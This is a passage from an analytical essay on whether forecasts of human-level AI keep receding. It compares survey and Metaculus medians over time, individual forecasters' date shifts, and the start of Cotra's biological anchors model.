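An outcome with a one-in-eight chance is unlikely, but it happens too often to refute the twenty-year forecast. Under the thirty-year median that AI Impacts found in the cleaned data, the chance rises to one in four. A toy model by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, quoted in an online edition of Falk and colleagues' chapter, treats the arrival of AI as a yearly coin toss. If the coin had a 10 per cent chance of coming up "AI" each year, the probability of 56 years without it would have been only 0.3 per cent, so the delay rules out the boldest forecasts but not the moderate ones.

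But the forecasters also had to compare twenty years with slower alternatives. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought a twenty-year and a hundred-year median equally plausible. By 2016, the continued absence of human-level AI was about five times as likely under the slower rate as under the faster one, so this person should have been 84 per cent confident in the slower rate. Their median wait would have grown from 41 years to 78, unless progress in AI had given them reasons to shorten it.

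In an online discussion of failed predictions of the Singularity, one participant conceded that a date that keeps receding is a potential warning sign, but compared fusion power, which is jokingly said to be always 25 years away, with an atom of promethium-145, whose expected decay never gets nearer either. The isotope's half-life is nearly 18 years, so an atom that has not yet decayed has an average of about 25 years left. Another participant replied that physicists expect this of the atom. This critic would be "very worried about the state of physics" if physicists had predicted that a sample would decay in a fixed time and had kept postponing the date without changing their hypotheses.

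The critic's argument is stronger. A single promethium atom has about a 10 per cent chance of lasting sixty years, but if one did, physicists would not revise the half-life, because they have already measured it from the decay of countless other atoms. Forecasters have no comparable record of other civilisations trying to build AI, so the wait on Earth is their main direct evidence of how long the job takes, and they have to learn from it. Many of them also gave reasons that implied a definite date, such as the year when computers would match an estimate of the brain's power. When such a year passes without AI, the forecaster has learned that the estimate was too low or that computing power wasn't enough, and should be able to explain which.

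### Telling a sound horizon from a biased one

A forecaster who defends a rolling twenty-year horizon by comparing the arrival of human-level AI to the decay of a radioactive atom must also accept the probabilities that follow. A constant hazard rate with a twenty-year median implies a 16 per cent chance of AI within five years, a 29 per cent chance within ten, and a 25 per cent chance that it takes more than forty. Someone who says "twenty years" but rules out the next ten is not assuming a constant hazard rate.

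Bostrom suggests that forecasters can rule out roughly the next fifteen years because they see no prototype. Suppose a forecaster in 2000 was certain for this reason that AI would not arrive before 2015, and gave 2020 as the median year. They were already certain that 2010 would come without AI, so its absence then gave them no reason to move the date. If they said 2030 in 2010, something else must have changed their mind, such as an unforeseen obstacle. One such obstacle may be bad luck, but a forecaster who meets one every decade should allow for future ones by naming a later date from the outset.

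These checks need more than a single year from each forecaster. In *Broad timelines* (2026), Ord argues for stating a broad spread of dates. He uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon. Kokotajlo's spread implies a 28 per cent chance that transformative AI, which need not match people at everything, arrives during the current US presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that, and 24 per cent later still. The median year is about 2031. If transformative AI has not arrived by January 2033, 37 per cent of the original probability remains, and about a third of that falls in the following four years. Someone who held these views and learned nothing else should then give a median date after 2037. This shift of at least six years would follow from the original forecast and would not be a sign of bias.

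Forecasters' reactions to news also help show whether their horizon is sound or was chosen because it sounds right. A sound horizon should shorten after a breakthrough and lengthen when a promising method fails.

A stronger test would use many technologies, since AI will arrive only once and almost any single date is compatible with a twenty-year median. If a forecaster gives each of twenty unrelated inventions a median arrival time of twenty years, about ten should exist after twenty years. A sound forecaster would see two or fewer by chance only about once in 5,000 times.

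## Whether surveys and forecasting sites still give the same distance

Since 2016, researchers have several times asked large groups an identically worded question about human-level AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus have been revising their answers to another question about it since 2020. The slope test works much better on series like these than on scattered public predictions.

### Medians from 1972 to 2026

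After Michie's 1972 survey, most of the next surveys were conducted between 2006 and 2013. Some polled whoever attended AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, or AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence. Muehlhauser found that the respondents in most of these surveys were outsiders to AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or people who weren't chosen by any objective standard, so the table below omits the surveys from both conferences.

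The one exception, in Muehlhauser's view, was a poll of the hundred most cited living AI scientists. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) included the poll in a larger survey that asked when a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The top scientists' median answer was 2050, but a few very late dates raised the mean to 2072.

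The longest survey series with fixed wording comes from AI Impacts. Respondents predict when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the same strict target used in the 2016 researcher survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with the 2022 one.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks both subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-range questions. The target in its 2022 tournament, described in Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), was a single system that could pass four tests, including a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a different target, a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals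 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

| Year asked | Respondents | What was to arrive | Median year | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human intelligence | 1992–2022 | 20–50 |
| 2012–13 | Several groups of experts | Most professions, at a typical person's level | 2040–2050 | 27–37 |
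| 2012–13 | Most cited AI scientists | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | One system that passes four tests | 2060 | 38 |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | The same | 2046 | 24 |
| 2026 (spring) | Panel superforecasters | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 | 21 |
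| 2026 (spring) | Panel experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |
| 2020 | Users of the forecasting site | General AI that passes a set of tests | About 2070 | About 50 |
| 2021 | The same | The same | 2049 | 28 |
| 2022 (October) | The same | The same | 2040 | 18 |
| 2023 | The same | The same | 2033 | 10 |
| 2025 (February) | The same | The same | 2030 | 5 |
| 2026 (February) | The same | The same | 2033 | 7 |
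| 2026 (middle) | The same | The same | 2030 | 4 |

No survey of AI researchers in the table from before 2023 has a median between 15 and 25 years ahead, with the possible exception of Michie's, whose answer options were too coarse to tell. Hadshar lists two more surveys, from 2018 and 2019, with median years of 2068 and 2060, which are 50 and 41 years ahead. People who volunteer a date therefore seem more inclined to say "twenty years" than their field as a whole. This fits the gap that AI Impacts had found earlier between surveys and public statements.

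The researchers' estimates did not fall into the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range until 2023, when they were near its upper end. Estimates by users of the forecasting site fell from above that range to below it in about two years.

### The researchers' dates

Between 2016 and 2022 the researchers' median year moved from 2061 to 2060, a slope of about −0.2. This is close to a fixed-date forecast, with the horizon shortening by seven years over six calendar years. In the next wave, little more than a year later, the median year was 13 years earlier. From 2016 to 2023 the slope was −2, so the horizon shrank by an average of three years per calendar year.

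The same surveys include a related question, with a different history, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Question | Median year, 2016 | Median year, 2022 | Median year, 2023 | Slope, 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | −0.2 |
| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 4.3 |

For occupations, the predicted date receded by 26 years in six years, much faster than the one year per year of Platt's law, and then moved 48 years closer in the next survey. In 2023, the dates for tasks and occupations were 69 years apart, though they should be nearly the same because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one version of the question or the other, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

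*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also points out that the median researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that machines would do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5 per cent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. People with worked-out views on the subject probably wouldn't give both answers. The size of the move in 2023 therefore means little, though its direction is more trustworthy because the answers to both questions moved the same way.

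The researchers also dated narrower milestones, and those predictions show some sign of a rolling horizon. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared predictions for 32 milestones made in 2016 and 2022. Over those six years, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, a slope of 0.5, halfway between a fixed date and Platt's law. Twelve of the 32 dates moved later by five years or more, so the researchers placed those milestones nearly as far away as before, or farther.

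Alexander thinks respondents choose a distance based on how hard a task sounds, giving about three years for easy-sounding tasks, five to ten for middling ones and about fifty for hard ones. This explanation fits the near milestones but not the far ones. The predicted date for proving publishable mathematical theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, for matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics competition from 2051 to 2027, and for writing a best-selling novel from 2046 to 2032. By 2022, no milestone on the list was more than fifteen years away.

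### The forecasting site

Forecasters can change their predictions at any time on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To count, a system must pass a Turing test, answer expert-level questions on any subject, do well in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or have a new scientific idea. The definition therefore doesn't quite match human-level AI, but it has stayed the same.

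Accounts of the site's 2020 forecasts differ. 80,000 Hours puts the median about fifty years away, whereas Alexander puts the site's AI questions in the late 2030s and early 2040s. The forecasts were fluctuating a good deal, and the two accounts may describe different months. The later trend is clearer. From October 2022 to February 2025, the date moved about ten years closer, a slope of about −4.

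The median has moved back and forth since then. It was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and 2033 by February 2026. By about the middle of 2026 it had moved back to 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the median moved seven months later in about seventeen months, a slope of 0.4.

The forecast date for an easier question on the same site, about a "weakly general" system, has slipped more steadily. That question also requires a Turing test, along with the SAT (an American college entrance exam), ambiguous sentences and a video game. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from about mid-2023, gives a median of January 2026, some 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. In December 2024 the date on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly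 general AI system be devised* was 11 December 2026. January 2026 passed with the question still open, and by mid-2026 the date was 3 September 2027.

Users postponed the date by twenty months in three years, a slope of a little over 0.5, so the horizon still shrank from two and a half years to just over one. Perhaps they postponed it because of one awkward test. Whatever the cause, the old pattern could return at a shorter distance. If people in 2031 still expect general AI in four or five years, they will have a rolling horizon again, and critics will have reason to complain.

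### The forecasting panels

The panel dates need more care than the table suggests. The 2026 medians are for the year of arrival *on condition that* AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance. To find the year by which the overall chance reaches one half, one needs the point where the conditional chance is

*0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 per cent*.

The experts gave a conditional chance of 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065, so 62.5 per cent falls at about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. It gives the experts a horizon of about 31 years, which is outside the fifteen-to-twenty-five-year range.

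Three expert figures in the table put the distance at 24 years, which gives 2046 for the 2022 tournament, 2047 for researchers in 2023 and 2050 for the 2026 panel. These figures do not establish a rolling horizon, because the groups and targets differ each time and the 2026 figure leaves out the possibility that AGI takes until after 2100. The change among superforecasters, from 2060 to 2047, is not a measured trend either.

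Answers from the 2022 tournament also depended heavily on how the organisers worded the question. The superforecasters expected a system to pass the four tests by 2060. When asked directly about cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or transform the economy as much, they gave it only a 13 per cent chance by 2070. In the same follow-up survey, about 26 per cent of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50 per cent chance by 2070, yet about 38 per cent agreed that it would arise within fifty years, or by 2072.

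The Forecasting Research Institute asked one panel question in the same words in summer 2025 and spring 2026. It asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of all participants, including the public, stayed within one level of their earlier answer. The rise is small but consistent with the shorter horizons, though it can't give a slope because the target year was fixed.

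### Weak points in the comparison

Thresholds changed from survey to survey, so a later date in one row may reflect a harder target. The samples changed too. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, and in 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. Response rates were low, at 21, 17 and 15 per cent in the three researcher surveys. People who had studied in Asia expected AI sooner and were less likely to reply, which would make the published dates slightly too late. Wording can also have a very large effect. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 when they answered in odds instead of percentages.

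The headline year in the researcher surveys also depends on the analysts' methods. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each respondent's answers, then combined the curves to get the headline year. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

These faults make small changes in the horizon impossible to interpret. But they are a poor explanation for the forecasting site's fall from 28 years to about 4, because the wording there stayed the same. A separate problem with the site is that its users seem unusually keen on AI.

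### Learning from evidence, or a new idea of what sounds reasonable

The simplest explanation for shorter horizons is that AI improved faster than people expected. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the researcher surveys of 2022 and 2023. According to Alexander, ChatGPT reached five of the milestones about three months after researchers had predicted they were four to ten years away. People whose short-term predictions turn out to be too late have reason to move their long-term predictions earlier as well.

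Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including one in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve an open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The computer-checked proof that Williams described followed in November and settled the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the prize list.

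Experts had disagreed widely on this point, and the median alone would have hidden those who expected such a solution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave an 81 per cent chance of one by 2040, while another quarter gave 30 per cent.

Alexander suggests, less flatteringly, that most respondents have never built a model of AI progress. When asked for a date, they choose one that conveys the right attitude, which is that the problem is hard but not hopeless and the people working on it deserve support. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, though a program had already beaten champions in 2019. People who miss that aren't basing their dates on the evidence. On this account, the answers moved to the 2040s because ChatGPT made such a date respectable.

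The timing of the moves on the forecasting site helps a little in judging whether users were reacting to publicity or learning carefully from evidence. The forecast for weakly general AI fell sharply around April 2022, when Google published a paper on its language model PaLM, which suggested that models would keep improving as they got larger. Few people outside the field noticed the paper. ChatGPT got much more public attention but hardly moved the forecast, and neither did GPT-4. This is the opposite of what we would expect if publicity drove the forecasts. But users had already cut about twenty years from the forecast after the release of GPT-3 in 2020 and then added fifteen back for no obvious reason, which doesn't look like careful learning either.

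No such check is possible for the AI researchers, because the technical results and the publicity both arrived between two waves of the survey. I lean towards evidence as the main cause of the change's direction, but I am much less confident that it explains the size. Even members of the slower-moving panel raised their expectations, and they had time to think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

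If forecasters are learning, they may be learning too slowly. Forecasters who took full account of the evidence should be surprised in both directions, but Todd finds that over the eighteen months to October 2026 progress was faster than nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected. In spring 2026, panel experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80 per cent success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

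The psychological view was meant to explain why the predicted distance stayed near twenty years for decades. If the answer that sounds reasonable can fall from 45 years to 24 in seven years among researchers, and from 28 to 5 in four years among forecasters, then social pressure may still shape the answers, but the psychological view no longer predicts any particular distance.

People with much shorter horizons have forecast recent progress fairly well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals with strong worries about the technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the same group's forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate.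 The group underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue. A year of mostly accurate benchmark forecasts is a reason to take these people seriously, but it doesn't test whether high scores lead to a machine that can do everything a person can.

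## Whether individual forecasters keep moving their dates

A group's horizon can stay steady even if nobody in it changes their date, because newcomers with later dates may be replacing older forecasters. A better test of whether individuals move their dates is to find forecasters who named a date twice, some years apart, and divide the shift in the date by the years between the two forecasts. As with the slopes for groups, 1 means a rolling horizon and 0 means a fixed date. Here, a bare year means the middle of that year, and a range means its midpoint.

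### Kurzweil, Legg and Vinge

Ray Kurzweil has named 2029 since 1999, when it was thirty years away, the same distance as in Platt's joke. The rules for his bet against Mitchell Kapor, *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), give 2029 as the year by which a computer will pass the test. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that his 2005 book gives the same year for both human-level hardware and human-level software. By the time of his 2024 book, other experts were saying two or three years, so he calls 2029 "a conservative view" in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*.

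His date therefore did not change in 25 years, while the horizon shrank from thirty years to five. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on a chart of how much computation a given sum of money buys, and that the trend was still on course for 2029. Because he was extrapolating from this trend, he had no reason to change the date as long as it held.

Kurzweil's prediction of what AI will achieve has changed more than the year he gives for it. The bet concerns a Turing test, but by 2024 he was using 2029 as the date for AI that can do everything any human can do, only better. ZME Science quotes him as allowing a few years after 2029 in which AI might still trail the best people at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays. This makes it harder to say what would count as a failed forecast.

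In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of a 1990 book, Kurzweil distinguished a disputed pass from one that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question. He expected reports of disputed passes in the first decade of the 21st century and an undisputed pass between 2020 and 2070. If his 2029 forecast is for an undisputed pass, his date moved 16 years earlier between 1990 and 1999, from a midpoint of 2045. If a disputed pass is enough, it moved more than twenty years later. Because 2029 lies within his original range for an undisputed pass, he may also have made his forecast more precise without changing his view.

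Kurzweil has kept the same date, which is evidence against a habit of postponing, but the lifespan law also predicts a fixed date. He was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029. He told BBC Science Focus that between about 2029 and 2035 medicine would start adding more than a year of life expectancy per year. But one man with an unusual interest in living forever isn't enough evidence to revive the law, and the chart is a reason for his date that has nothing to do with his age.

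Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has been almost as consistent. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) records that in about 2000 Legg, like Kurzweil, was predicting AGI for the late 2020s. In 2025 he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028.

In notes added to his essay in 2003, Vinge still thought his range of 2005 to 2030 was reasonable. He had little reason to change it, because the range had not yet begun and the absence of superhuman intelligence in 2003 was no evidence against it. Still, someone with a rolling horizon would have said 2015 to 2040. Vinge died in 2024, six years before the end of his range.

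### What Moravec said in 1988

The roboticist Hans Moravec is the clearest candidate for a forecaster who postponed his date. According to the same post on the AI Futures Model, in 1988 he predicted AGI for 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. His forecast slipped thirty years in eleven, or about 2.7 years for each year that passed.

Readers of Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, disagree about his original forecast. He expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the brain's computing power by about 2010, and an ordinary personal computer to match it by about 2030. Readers who think human-level AI will appear as soon as any machine is powerful enough take the first date, and those who think it needs cheap hardware take the second. Some record 2028, forty years after the book.

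| Date read into the 1988 book | Date given in 1999 | Shift | Shift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2040 | 30 years | 2.7 |
| 2028 | 2040 | 12 years | 1.1 |
| 2030 | 2040 | 10 years | 0.9 |

On the two later readings, Moravec's horizon is an almost perfect rolling one, staying forty-odd years away. On the earliest reading, his record is worse, because the horizon grew from 22 years to 41. The later readings seem fairer, since the 1999 date was for capable robots in general use, which is closer to cheap hardware than to a single supercomputer. On all three readings, the date slipped by at least a decade.

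### The AI Futures Project

The best recent record comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. They have reconstructed their own median dates for AGI, by which they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a stricter standard than human-level AI. Some early entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses based on the chance he gave for 2040, and his November 2020 entry is for a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

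| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
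| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The slope for Kokotajlo depends heavily on which entries in his column are compared. Between December 2022 and January 2025 his date did not move. Between December 2022 and January 2026 it moved later by 1.1 years per year, and a critic who saw only those two entries would conclude that he always says "about five years". Between November 2020 and April 2026 it moved earlier by 0.2 years per year, which is close to a fixed date, and his horizon fell from nearly ten years to about three.

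In 2021, Lifland kept his date late partly because he assumed that people who work on AI are biased towards early dates or selected for expecting them. He brought it forward by ten years in 2022 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks. By 2024 he had brought it forward again, perhaps influenced by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had brought her own median forward by about ten years. He can't fully remember why he moved from 2038 to 2035, but thinks it was at least partly because he spent time around people who expected AI sooner. The psychological view describes this kind of social influence, which here made his date earlier.

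In 2025 both men instead moved their dates later. Kokotajlo's moved by three and a half years in twelve months, mostly before the group published a new forecasting model in December. That model's central forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does all the work of a company's best programmers much faster and more cheaply, was the end of 2031. The version behind *AI 2027* had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on whether progress accelerated, so the new forecast was three to five years later.

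Most of the delay came from corrections to the model. In the five-year comparison, about two years came from giving AI a smaller role in speeding up AI research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out the fact that improvements get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early systems. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from new estimates of the model's other settings, including some disappointing results on long tasks.

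Lifland's own forecast moved much less, because he had never fully trusted the old model. In April 2025 his median for the superhuman coder was 2030, well after the model's. Some newspapers later made the delay look longer by comparing the old work's most likely year with the new work's median.

Three months after the December model, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a slightly easier milestone, the "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

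They gave several reasons. New models had kept completing longer tasks, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person, and better measurements suggested that this length was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Coding agents had also become far more useful and popular. Finally, the model Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut the task length he thought full automation required from three years to one. If task length doubles steadily every four months, that cut accounts for about six of the roughly seventeen months by which his date moved.

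In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported slightly earlier dates again, after adding two new ways to estimate when coding will be automated. It also said that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so any later comparison has to account for that assumption. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised that summer, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research, which is harder than automating coding.

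Both men use the same model and see the same data, yet their AGI dates were still about four years apart in spring 2026, so much of each date evidently still depends on judgement. A reader pointed out in August that the gap was not closing as the dates approached, and Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

The group also compares the pace of real events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. It put the pace at about 65 per cent of the scenario's in April 2026 and at 70 to 90 per cent in August. At 65 per cent, a year of real time covers 0.65 years of the scenario, so a reader who kept expecting the remaining events to run on schedule would see the final date slip by 0.35 years per year. The date would slip by a full year per year, a slope of 1, only if the pace were zero. This helps distinguish a late forecast from a rolling one, because the intermediate events in a late forecast still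 happen.

### Hassabis, Musk and Patel

In autumn 2024 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that AGI could be as little as ten years away. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying the next year that it was three to five years away. He set a demanding benchmark, an AI that could come up with a new Riemann hypothesis or discover relativity from what Einstein knew. In March 2025 he said five to ten years, and at a summit in India in early 2026 he said "maybe within five years", if one or two breakthroughs came.

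From autumn 2024 to early 2026, his date moved earlier by nearly four years, a slope of about −3. The true change may be larger, because the first forecast gave an earliest date ("as soon as") and the second gave a latest one ("within"). The slope over the final year of that period depends entirely on which interview is used as the starting point. Measured from "three to five years", the date moved later by about two years per year, but measured from "five to ten", it moved earlier by almost as much.

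Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, comes closest to a rolling horizon. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, a prediction Taylor grades as mostly false. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". His deadline moved one year later in one year, a slope of 1. But in the interview that ZME Science quotes, Kurzweil remembered Musk saying in 2024 that it would take two years. That would make the deadline 2026 both times, a slope of 0.

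The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has no AI company to promote and had been more doubtful than most people who cover the field. In 2025, his median date for an AI that could do his small firm's taxes as well as a competent manager, including chasing missing receipts, was 2028. Early in 2026, he would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, Patel said he now expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

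A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. If "the better part of a decade" means seven years, his date moved at least three years earlier in less than a year, though superintelligence is a higher bar than matching the best experts. His reasoning is weakest where it extends progress in mathematics to everything else, because much other expert work can't be checked immediately by a computer, as a proof can.

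### What the shifts can show

| Forecaster | Statements compared | Dates named | Shift per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1999 and 2024 | 2029 both times | 0 |
| Legg | About 2000 and 2025 | Late 2020s, then 2028 | About 0 |
| Vinge | 1993 and 2003 | 2005–2030 both times | 0 |
| Moravec | 1988 and 1999 | 2010, 2028 or 2030, then 2040 | 2.7, 1.1 or 0.9 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 and April 2026 | 2030, then about mid-2029 | −0.2 |
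| Lifland | 2021 and April 2026 | 2060, then about mid-2033 | −5.7 |
| Hassabis | Autumn 2024 and early 2026 | Late 2034, then early 2031 | About −3 |
| Musk | 2024 and 2025 | 2025 or 2026, then 2026 | 1 or 0 |
| Patel | Early 2026 and November 2026 | 2033 or later, then 2030 | −3 or steeper |

Of the four forecasters with ten years or more between statements, three kept their dates and one postponed. Including Good, whose guesses slipped by about 1.4 years per year in the 1960s, would raise the number who postponed to two. So not everyone who predicts AI keeps pushing the date back. Turnover among forecasters is also a plausible explanation for the steady horizon in the public record, since Kurzweil, Legg and Vinge each started with a date roughly 25 to 30 years ahead and then kept it.

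The sample can't show how common either habit is. People remember Kurzweil's date partly because he never changed it, and a forecaster who quietly dropped an old date may have left no second statement to find. A better sample would be the 45 AI researchers who answered both the 2016 and the 2022 surveys, because nobody selected them for keeping a date or getting one wrong. Comparing each person's two answers would separate changes of mind from changes in who replied.

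### The suspicion of a new, shorter rolling horizon

Some observers suspect that the leaders of AI companies have replaced "twenty years" with "a few years", which is near enough to attract investors and staff. Taylor's collection for 2025 includes many such dates. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought it quite likely that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the current US presidential term. The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis, also quoted in the collection, thinks the companies' dates have almost nothing to do with what will happen.

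Short-range predictions give the suspicion some support. Taylor judged nine of twelve predictions about 2025 too optimistic about AI. One was Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-range predictions tend to be those who expect the most progress, which may be why this result differs from the surveys, where most respondents underestimated progress. Several of the misses were also small. For example, one forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI seems to have solved one the following September.

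Two years is too short a time to show that a forecaster with a horizon of only a few years keeps moving the date. Suppose a company leader says "three to five years" at the start of 2024 and again at the start of 2026. The leader may still have the same date in mind, because the start of 2029 is five years from the first statement and three from the second. The date would have to have moved only if the leader said the same thing again in 2028. Even a forecaster with a sound median of three years, based on a constant hazard rate, would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing no AGI after two years and repeating "three years".

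The company forecasts are themselves slight evidence for early dates. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to the fact that AI company researchers it respects have been repeating their early dates with more conviction, in public and in private. It argues that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. But this holds only to the extent that the researchers would have said something different had the work been going badly, and those who say "a few years" out of habit would have said the same thing.

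Forecasts with short horizons can be tested sooner. Nine years without human-level AI would count as heavily against a median that stays three years away as sixty years do against one that stays twenty years away. Forecasts that name a date can be tested sooner still. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks, would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned this into a testable claim and gave it a chance of about 6 per cent.

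Not everyone in Taylor's collection has moved to a forecast of a few years. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks human-level AI needs a new paradigm, writes that nobody knows when it will come and that he tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years". This range is an openly rolling horizon with a midpoint of fifteen years.

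## The dispute over the 2020 biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, completed the "biological anchors" model, which gave a median year of 2052. It is the best-documented test of the idea that building a detailed model should make a forecaster less prone to habit than picking a year by feel. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, replied that 169 pages of calculation had led Open Philanthropy to the same thirty years that Platt's law predicts for everybody.

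Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked readers not to share the main graphs widely, because there might be errors and the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". Like Karnofsky in 2016, she was forecasting transformative AI, which would probably require a system about as intelligent as a person.

### From brains to a date

Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that someone could afford to buy. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander 2022) describes the steps. Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain does between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations (steps of arithmetic) a second, with 10¹⁵ as a middle figure. Cotra assumed that engineers would be ten times less efficient than evolution, which raised the figure to 10¹⁶. If each parameter (adjustable number) in a neural network accounts for ten operations,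 the network needs 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten thousand times as many as the language model GPT-3 had.

Training a network takes far more computation than running it, and how much more depends on how long the system must act before it gets feedback on its performance. Feedback takes a second for a gambler at a slot machine but may take ten years for the founder of a company. Cotra didn't claim to know which case was closer to the truth, so she used three feedback times. She also added three estimates that start from something other than a brain-sized network.

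| Anchor | Operations needed for training, with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback in hours | 10³³ | 30% |
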